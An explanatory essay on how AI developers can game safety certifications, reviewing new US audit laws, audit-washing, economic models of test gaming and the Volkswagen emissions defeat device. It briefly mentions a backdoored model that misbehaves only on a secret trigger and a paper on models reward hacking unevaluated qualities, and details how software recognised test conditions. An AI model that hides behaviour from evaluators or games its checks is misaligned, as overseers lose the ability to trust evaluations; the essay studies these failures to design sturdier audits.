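# Certification Gaming: How AI Developers Can Look Transparent Without Being So, and Which Audits Resist It

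## What a certificate claims and what it earns

An AI certificate is a statement, by a developer or a third party, that an AI system or the company behind it meets a stated requirement. The company being examined is the auditee, and the person or firm examining it is the auditor. Similar certificates have long been routine for company accounts, electrical goods and aircraft. They are new for the most capable AI models, and most of the American laws that provide for outside auditors date from 2026. Few customers or governments can examine a large AI model themselves, so most rely on someone else's report of what it does.

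That reliance gives a developer a reason to be legible, and also a reason to just look legible, which can be easier. Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can find out what a system does and why. Certification gaming means raising one's chance of getting a certificate without improving what the certificate is supposed to certify.

Verification theater is a related term for checks that reassure people but could never have revealed the problem they supposedly rule out. Suppose an auditor looks for a secret trigger phrase in a chatbot by typing in a few hundred ordinary questions. A model built to misbehave only on that phrase would answer all of them normally. The check is theater even if the auditor is honest and the developer has hidden nothing, whereas gaming is something the auditee does.

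### One certification from start to finish

The most complete example on paper is an Illinois act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, so no developer has yet been through the process, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill (the version prepared for a final vote), sets out each step.

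The act requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer writes the framework and sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A framework with high thresholds and few promises is easier to follow than an ambitious one, but a clean audit report would look much the same for either.

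The developer then makes a claim by publishing a transparency report before or upon releasing a new model. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every sentence in the summary can be accurate even if the summary omits the most worrying result.

The bill gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Most of the evidence consists of records that the developer made. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Miranda Bogen, who leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, observed that outsiders may lack the logging data they would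 need to tell whether the information a company hands over is correct.

The Illinois audit tests less than its name suggests. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The report must describe the methodology, but nothing in the list of its required contents obliges the auditor to run the model. A developer could fully follow a weak framework, pass the audit, and release a dangerous system. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a rival design, makes the same distinction in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* between auditing a company's paperwork and crash-testing its product.

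The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires an independent audit of a specific bias metric, which Bogen considers useful for comparing companies but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

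After the test, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any "material deviations". Both phrases leave room for a lenient reading. The bill does limit the pressure that comes from the developer paying the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The certificate is the lead auditor's signature on the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The public therefore sees less than the auditor saw, and sees it only once a year, though the company may release modified models between audits. Certificates also differ in how much work the auditors did, so a January 2026 proposal would grade audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

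Finally, a compliant developer avoids civil penalties, which Levi and colleagues put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The larger reward is probably what customers and officials infer. They can easily take "an independent auditor found substantial compliance" to mean "the model is safe", which no one in the chain has claimed.

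### Gaming, fraud, honest error and secrecy

Not every gap between appearance and fact is gaming, and the Illinois bill treats several of the alternatives separately.

Fraud involves a false statement, such as reporting a biological-weapons evaluation that the developer never ran. The bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. If a software fault cuts off a model's answers during a hacking test, for example, the developer may honestly but wrongly report that the model cannot hack.

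Secrecy can also be legitimate. A developer that blacks out the passage on how it guards its model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behavior) is keeping useful information from thieves. The bill allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, provided the developer keeps the original for five years and describes what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. A reader of the public copy can't tell whether a passage was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. Only someone with the unredacted text can, which is a good part of the reason to have an auditor.

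A developer can game an audit without making a false statement. It could learn which published list of dangerous chemistry questions the auditor relies on, then train its model to refuse those questions while leaving it willing to answer the same requests in other words. The reported refusal rate and the auditor's signature would both be genuine, but presenting that rate as proof of general safety might well count as misleading under the Illinois wording. The border between gaming and fraud is therefore not sharp, though Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner when their software recognized an emissions test, clearly committed fraud. A prosecutor who has to find a lie will miss most gaming, which a better test is more likely to catch.

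### From greenwashing to audit-washing

Environmental campaigners coined "greenwashing" for companies that present themselves or their products as kinder to the environment than they are. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, adapted the word to AI. It describes a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them, though the author notes that these figures come from a hostile book and could mislead. The author expected that as money and talent flowed into AI safety, more people would misleadingly present their projects as helping it. The post's example was a startup that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the safest path to general intelligence.

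The word "safety-washing" may be older than the post. One commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly in conversation and on social media. It now has a settled meaning, which is presenting work or products as safer, or more devoted to safety, than they are. A company can do this by building up a safety team and featuring it in publicity while giving it little power.

*Safetywashing* also concedes that greenwashing often does some good, a point that later uses of the word "safetywashing" tend to drop. The author guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Similarly, a shallow audit may still lead a company to write down procedures it had never recorded, or to appoint someone to answer for them. It is washing when people come to believe more than the audit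 established, and that gap can be large even when the audit was better than nothing.

Goodman and Tréhu added audit-washing to this family of terms in 2022, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to claim compliance that it does not establish. They warned that an inadequate audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. One of their examples is the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires of companies that settle cases with it. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of them suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. They explain that such an assessment measures a firm against its own goals rather than an outside standard. The Illinois audit partly does the same, since one of the duties it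 checks is whether the developer follows a framework the developer wrote.

Their longest case shows a different failure. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from outside experts, who delivered a sharply critical 89-page report in July 2020. Facebook could still say it had submitted to an audit, even though no standard defined what counted as failing, nothing obliged the company to act on the findings, and its chief operating officer announced that it would not make every change the auditors proposed.

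### Where the law calls for an outside auditor

According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three US states have laid the groundwork for third-party audits of frontier models. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers in some of these states. The three differ widely in how far they have gone.

Only Illinois requires an audit, but California has created a framework for audits through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered persons from conducting covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing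 laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organization or undergo an audit to operate in the state. The definition of "audit" also narrowed before enactment. An earlier version, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, covered audits of whether an AI system or model complies with state law, as well as assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers the internal controls, processes or systems needed for legal compliance, which shifts the audit's focus somewhat from the model to the company's procedures.

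Virginia has gone the least far. Its bill originally would have licensed verification organizations (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026), but the act that passed orders a feasibility study, with a report due by November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). A bill before the New York State Legislature would accredit verifiers and set how much access developers must give them.

A federal proposal would put a much stronger claim on the certificate. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) pairs a yearly compliance audit like that of Illinois with a second review for the very largest developers. A federally licensed verifier would judge in the second review whether risk mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That claim is much closer to what the public wants to know, but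 it is far harder to establish.

The European Union leaves much of the certifying to companies. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions, check their own conformity through a procedure called internal control. They then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. An outside body assesses biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied official technical standards, as well as AI built into products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), groups parts of the EU act with the California and New York transparency laws as regimes in which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks.

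### What legibility earns

As of December 2026 the rewards are uneven, and several exist only in proposals.

Market access is potentially the most valuable benefit a certificate can earn. Starting January 1, 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file, a requirement that is easy to meet because the statement consists mainly of identifying details. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes federal vetting as formally voluntary, with the White House steering releases through executive orders and export controls. The value of passing depends on what happens when a model fails, and the industry's proposals disagree about that. According to Fathom's comparison, Anthropic would let government block or deter a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give government only an advisory role.

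Procurement operates on a smaller scale but is already in use. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California has tightened its oversight of AI vendors seeking state contracts and requires them to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content.

Legal protection has been the most contested reward. Early versions of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. By October 2025 the co-founder of Fathom, which backed the bill, was telling reporters that the type of legal protection would change, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The enacted law dropped the presumption. It makes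 an audit performed to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show a jury the certificate, but the jury is free to disregard it.

Other designs differ on legal protection. Fathom still promises "legal clarity" to companies that opt in to verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires federal evaluation before release and gives no blanket safe harbor, with liability for severe harm as the backstop. Illinois offers more limited relief, treating a developer as compliant with the state act if it meets a designated federal standard that is at least as strict, including on audits.

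Lower insurance premiums are still mostly a potential benefit of certification. An insurer has a reason to charge an audited developer less if it expects the audit to influence a court, but SB 813 does not mention insurance.

The remaining benefit is reputation, which needs no statute. Fathom describes what participating companies would earn as "a trusted signal". That signal depends on the public seeing some of the process, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the White House's testing regime was a black box and so could not build trust. California's legislators seem to have worried instead that the public would trust too readily. SB 813 requires the state agency to post a prominent notice that publishing its audit criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system or model.

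## Why a reward for looking transparent draws effort into appearances

Market access, protection in court and a good reputation all depend on what outsiders can see of a developer's work. A developer with a limited number of engineers has to decide how many should make its models safer and how many should prepare for the audit. Economists studied this kind of choice long before anyone audited AI, mostly using teachers, salespeople and building contractors as examples. Their models specify fairly exactly when a reward for looking good displaces real work.

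### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of this problem. An employer hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The effort costs the agent an amount C and brings the employer a benefit B. The employer sees only signals of the effort, which contain random error, so it pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each signal. The agent dislikes risk and wants extra pay because its income depends partly on luck. The best contract maximizes B minus C minus the cost of that risk.

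Their leading example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a standardized test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The best commission on basic skills is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the test's random error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂, the important term, measures how much harder one task gets when the teacher does more of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the teacher's attention, and the school should pay less for test scores. If they compete strongly enough, the best commission is zero or negative. If C₁₂ is negative, teaching one thing makes it easier to teach the other, and the school should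 pay more.

The result is starker for a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. Suppose that a job done without attention to detail is worthless, and that the contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever way he spends it. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all his effort to punctuality, so the best contract is a flat fee. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk, but it assumes that he will do some good work without a bonus because he takes some pleasure in it.

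The teacher and the contractor neglect one useful task for another, but certification gaming is worse because it draws effort into a useless one. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a 1989 case of this kind, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. Their model can cover such cases because it allows the agent to influence a signal through activities the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounting figures.

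### A developer that can improve the model or the score

Suppose an auditor publishes a safety score, and each point is worth b to the developer in extra sales or easier market access. The developer chooses how much real effort, e, and cosmetic effort, g, to make. Real effort makes the model safer, while cosmetic effort only raises the score. Each unit of real effort adds one point and each unit of cosmetic effort adds two, so the score is e + 2g.

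The developer also values real effort at v = 1 per unit for its own reasons. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives one such reason. It models firms that build products on a provider's AI model. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay the provider more for access to a safer one, with or without a certificate.

If both kinds of effort draw on the same engineers, the cost depends on the total, and the developer maximizes

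b(e + 2g) + ve − (e + g)²/2

One more unit of real effort brings in b + v, and one more unit of cosmetic effort brings in 2b. Each adds e + g to the cost. The developer therefore puts all its effort into whichever brings in more, which is cosmetic effort when 2b > b + v, or b > v. If b < v, the developer supplies e = b + v and no cosmetic effort. If b > v, it supplies g = 2b and no real effort.

With no reward, real effort is 1. A modest reward of b = 0.5 raises it to 1.5, as intended. Real effort climbs toward 2 as b approaches 1, then falls to zero. At b = 1.5 the developer supplies three units of cosmetic effort and scores 6, four times its score at b = 0.5.

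Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual summary of such cases. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) words it as a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The example suggests a narrower version, in which the score becomes useless only when the reward exceeds what the developer would have given up for safety anyway. At b = 0.5, the score is already a target, but every point of it comes from real work.

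Past that point, the score can even rank developers in the wrong order. At b = 1.5, a more conscientious developer with v = 2 still prefers real effort, supplies 3.5 units of it and scores 3.5. The developer with v = 1 does nothing to make its model safer but scores 6, so a customer who compares the two scores will buy that model.

### When certification helps despite gaming

The collapse depends on the same engineers doing both the real and the cosmetic work. If lawyers and report writers did the cosmetic work instead, neither kind of work would slow the other down. The cost would then be e²/2 + g²/2, and the developer would choose e = b + v and g = 2b, which both rise with the reward.

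| Reward b | Shared staff: e | Shared staff: g | Shared staff: score | Separate staff: e | Separate staff: g | Separate staff: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 8.5 |

With separate staff and b = 1.5, gaming accounts for 6 of the 8.5 points, so anyone who reads the score as a measure of safety will badly overestimate how safe the model is. The model is still much safer than without the reward. The ranking also stays the same, since the developer with v = 2 would score 9.5.

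Most developers probably fall somewhere between separate and fully shared staff. Adding a term c·e·g to the separate costs covers this range, from c = 0 for separate staff to c = 1 for fully shared staff. When the developer does both kinds of work, real effort equals (v + b(1 − 2c))/(1 − c²). It rises with the reward if c is below one half and falls if c is above. The threshold is one half because each unit of cosmetic effort adds two points. If it added four, the threshold would be one quarter.

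Certification therefore displaces real work when the reward is large, gaming the score takes little effort, and the people doing the gaming would otherwise have made the model safer. It helps on balance when the reward is modest or when gaming mostly occupies people who would not have been doing safety work. It is an open empirical question which case describes frontier developers. Report writers are easy to hire, but an engineer who can tune a model to a known test could probably also have fixed the model.

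With shared staff, if a unit of cosmetic effort adds k points, the developer switches at b = v/(k − 1), and if k is 1 or less it never switches. An auditor can lower k by using random or secret test questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, which in this example would bring c closer to zero.

Two recent papers apply their model to AI. In Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), the agent is the AI model itself, and its designer can evaluate only some of the qualities that matter. They prove that the trained model puts too little effort into every quality outside the evaluation. They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs a separate check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make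 190. The proof assumes a fixed budget of effort, as in the shared-staff case. This assumption fits a model with limited computation better than a company that can hire.

Haupt and colleagues treat the AI company as the agent and ask how much weight a benchmark should give each question. For a single question, their answer is xw/(x + rs), where w is the social value of improvement, x is how cheaply the company can improve, r is its aversion to risk, and s is the random variation in results. If x equals rs, the weight should be half of w. In the open collection of questions they examined, the cheapest way to improve was supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) for about half the questions and pretraining (the long initial stage) for only 14 percent. They conclude that equal weights, which benchmarks usually use, would steer companies toward whatever fine-tuning can fix.

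### Why gaming gathers at the pass mark

These models pay the agent for every point, whereas most certificates, like the Illinois finding of substantial compliance, are pass or fail.

Suppose the pass mark is 10, passing is worth 0.5, and developers can no longer change how safe their models are. As before, g units of cosmetic effort add 2g points and cost g²/2. A developer that is d points short needs d/2 units, which cost d²/8. This is less than 0.5 if d is less than 2, so developers with true scores between 8 and 10 will raise their scores to exactly 10. Developers above 10 already pass, and those below 8 won't try because gaming would cost them more than passing is worth. Under a reward per point, all of these developers would game by the same amount. An auditor who finds many results at the pass mark and almost none just below it therefore has good reason to suspect gaming.

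If developers can still do real work with separate staff, the mark also prompts a little of it. Developers close a gap with the least effort by gaining four fifths of the missing points through gaming and one fifth by improving the model.

One remedy is to raise the passing score. If a true score of 10 is good enough, the auditor can demand 12. Developers with true scores between 10 and 12 will inflate them to 12, those below 10 will find that too costly, and so only developers who are good enough will pass. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) shows that this remedy works beyond the example. In its model, a product exceeds or misses a standard by some margin, and a regulator wants to approve exactly the products that meet the standard. The manufacturer always wants approval and can secretly falsify the margin that goes into the test. Falsifying costs more the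 further the false margin is from the true one, and the cost can include expected fines. The model also assumes that one large falsification costs no more than two smaller ones covering the same distance, and, roughly, that it is harder to fake a better result than a worse one.

The best test depends on how much falsification costs. In the paper's example, true margins are spread evenly from −3 to 2, approval is worth 1, and falsifying upward by a distance d costs γd/(1 + d), where γ scales the cost.

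- At γ = 2 the best pass mark is 1. A product that exactly meets the standard would have to spend 1 to reach it, which is all that approval is worth, so no product below the standard tries. Every compliant product passes and no other does. The only manufacturers who falsify are those whose products deserved to pass.
- At γ = 1.3 even the highest possible mark doesn't deter everyone. The regulator has to approve some substandard products at random, about 13 percent of those just below the standard, so that their makers do as well by being honest.
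- At γ = 1 the regulator must also turn away a fifth of the compliant products.
- If falsification is free, no test reveals anything.

The remedy has drawbacks. Honest firms near the line pay for falsification that benefits nobody directly, and Perez-Richet and Skreta find that manufacturers can lose more than half of what they would have gained under perfect information. The regulator also has to know γ. A regulator who overestimates the cost of gaming will set the mark too low and let substandard products through, and nobody has a good estimate of that cost for AI models. Finally, products in their model have a fixed quality, so the test can sort them but can't give anyone a reason to improve them.

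Graded tests work better than pass-or-fail tests if the regulator can see how much a manufacturer falsifies. Suppose a test gives high, middle and low grades, and products that honestly earn a middle grade are, on average, only just good enough to approve. Any falsification lowers the average quality of products with that grade, so the regulator stops approving them, and the manufacturer loses approvals it would have won by being honest. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when there are only two levels of quality, the best graded test gives the regulator at least half the benefit of perfect information, even if falsification is free. They assume the regulator detects falsification perfectly, which no AI auditor can do.

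### How little a certifier may choose to reveal

So far the tester has wanted to inform the public. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that wants to make money. The certifier can discover a product's true quality, commits in advance to a rule about what it will disclose, and has no competitors. Lizzeri found that its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still capture much of the gain from trade.

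In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) explain how a certificate can sell even if it gives buyers no information. For a simple example, suppose qualities range evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. The certifier charges just under 50 and certifies everyone who pays. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has quality 0, so practically every seller pays. Certified products sell for 50, the average quality. Buyers learn nothing, and the certifier keeps nearly all the money. A seller of quality 90 would like to prove it but has no way to do so. Widespread demand for a certificate is therefore poor evidence that it is informative.

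The result depends on its assumptions. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, by Quesada and Peyrache, attributes the certifier's withholding of information to buyers being indifferent to risk, but hospitals and banks buying AI systems presumably care about risk. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that can charge more for a better certificate loses no profit by revealing everything, whereas one limited to a flat fee maximizes its profit by lumping good and bad sellers together. The Illinois ban on result-based fees could therefore make audits less informative. However, the ban also removes an incentive to be lenient that this model leaves out, and the state's requirements for the report's contents offset some of the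 lost information.

In Lizzeri's model the seller knows its own quality, but AI developers often don't know what their models can do. Celik and Strausz allow for this and find that a monopoly certifier gets the seller to reveal everything it already knows but limits new testing. An informative test is worth most to strong sellers. If the certifier offers one to weak sellers, strong sellers will want to pose as weak, and the certifier must let strong sellers keep more money to prevent this. In the paper's main example the certifier does no testing, even though testing is free. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should push for more testing, which weighs against audits that only review the developer's own records.

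A coarse certificate can still be useful. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance meets a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives its exact energy use. A voluntary scheme gives no information about the companies that stay out. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) shows that a very precise certificate can lead the certifier to set a fee that only some sellers pay, so a vaguer, cheaper certificate can give the market more information overall.

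Even a profit-seeking certifier can lead sellers to make better products. In Albano and Lizzeri (2001), *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, sellers choose higher quality when a certifier is present, though not as high as they would if buyers could see quality directly.

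## Emissions defeat devices and the road tests that followed

Carmakers have faced pass-or-fail emissions tests for decades, and diesel emissions are the best-documented case of a company using software to game such a test. A carmaker can't sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it submits results from a standard laboratory test and its own description of the car's emission controls.

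A defeat device is a part or program that makes a product behave better under test conditions than in normal use. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that its employees had put such software in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States from 2009 through 2015. Supervisors of the company's engineers had realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would attract enough buyers and still meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases.

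### How the software recognized a test

In the laboratory, the car stands on a dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn, and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The American city schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish these schedules so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that manufacturers also learn from the published schedules exactly what to program the car to look for.

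Contag and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of the engine control unit, a small computer that the supplier Bosch made for Volkswagen and others. Some of their documents came from car-tuning websites, so they could not be certain that all were authentic, but they checked the key parts against the code. The defeat device has the innocuous name "acoustic condition" in the code. In its mature form, it worked in three steps.

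1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted temperatures ran from −50 to 140 °C, so almost any start qualified, and the car began in test mode.
2. The software then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It held up to seven pairs of curves, each giving the least and the most distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular schedule. Several pairs closely matched official tests.
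3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair at least once, the software ruled out a test and switched to road mode. A few other signs, such as a high count of engine revolutions, could also end test mode.

At the average speed of the American city test, a car covers about 3.5 miles in ten minutes. At 60 miles per hour it covers ten, so the software could soon rule out that test on an ordinary highway trip. The software did not have to be right every time. If it classified a road trip as a test, the car only ran cleaner than Volkswagen wanted, but if it classified a test as a road trip, the company could have lost its certificate. Contag and colleagues found that the defeat devices they studied all erred toward classifying road trips as tests.

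In road mode the software changed the fuel injection and could recirculate less exhaust gas through the engine. Recirculating exhaust lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, against a required 120,000. The larger 3-liter engines, which Audi designed, injected less of the urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides. Because the cars used less urea, buyers could get more trunk space from a smaller tank and lower service bills from less frequent servicing, but they had no way to notice the extra nitrogen oxides.

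In 2012 Volkswagen's engineers came to suspect that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and that the extra strain was breaking their exhaust systems. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode instead of test mode and switched when it detected a test. They also made it check whether the steering wheel was turning, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. The company installed the new software in existing cars during routine maintenance and told customers that the update would improve their vehicles.

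Other devices were much simpler. From 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. Official tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, which was technically consistent with using a timer.

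Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's device. It flagged 406 potential devices in 926 versions of engine software spanning eight years. They could do this only because they already knew what the device looked like. They consider it nearly impossible to discover such software during a laboratory test, because the software is designed to keep the car's emissions low there.

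### How researchers and regulators found it

The discovery began with a small research contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group that wanted to know how European-designed diesels performed on American roads. The first contact was in November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) at West Virginia University. Their center proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

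Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They drove three cars fitted with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust. The five routes covered highways and city streets in Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the centers of San Diego and San Francisco. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

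| Car | Control system | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nitrogen oxide trap | 0.022 g/km, a pass | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, a pass | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

The researchers had warmed the cars up before the road tests, so a cold start, which normally raises emissions, could not explain the gap. They had also scanned all three cars for error codes, so a fault could not explain it either. Car C used the same kind of technology as Car B and mostly met the limit, which suggests that the technology was not to blame. Thompson and colleagues still confined their conclusions to these three vehicles.

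They also drove Car B nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches of highway under cruise control. A tester who happened to choose only such roads would have passed the car.

The report did not name the cars' makes. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) identifies them as a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat.

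The road measurements proved that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. For more than a year, the two regulators ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered fixes that left the device in place. In March 2015, Audi employees assured the California regulator that the 3-liter cars did not have the same problem. The regulator approved the new models the next day, although they also contained a defeat device.

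Regulators got the truth by threatening to withhold the certification Volkswagen needed for its 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors responded by approving a script for continuing to conceal the defeat device. On August 19, 2015, one employee disobeyed the script and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the device on September 3.

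The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18. It covered roughly 482,000 cars with the smaller engine, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide, the Norwegian news site Digi.no reports in *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

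### Penalties, and the line between cheating and tuning

Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, and the company accepted an outside monitor for three years. Good Morning America put Volkswagen's total U.S. bill at about $20 billion by then. The worldwide total has since passed €32 billion, according to Digi.no. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

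Volkswagen's flagrant device accounts for only part of the pollution that laboratory tests missed. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average they emitted more than six times that limit, according to an account from the University of Michigan. Most of these manufacturers did not hide what their software did and said that the law exempted it.

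The law allows exemptions. Under American rules, software is suspect if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The manufacturer must disclose and justify any such function, but may keep it if, for instance, it protects the engine from damage or the official test already substantially includes those conditions. ICCT's *Defeat Devices Under the U.S. and EU Passenger Vehicle Emissions Testing Regulations* (2016) explains that the European definition also refers to reduced effectiveness in normal use. A carmaker that reduces exhaust recirculation to protect the engine can therefore argue that it is merely tuning the car.

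On July 10, 2026, the High Court in England defined "defeat device" in a way that favors carmakers. About 1.6 million car owners have sued a range of manufacturers, and the first liability trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it does so. It isn't enough for owners to show that the controls work less well on the road. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limit outside the laboratory.

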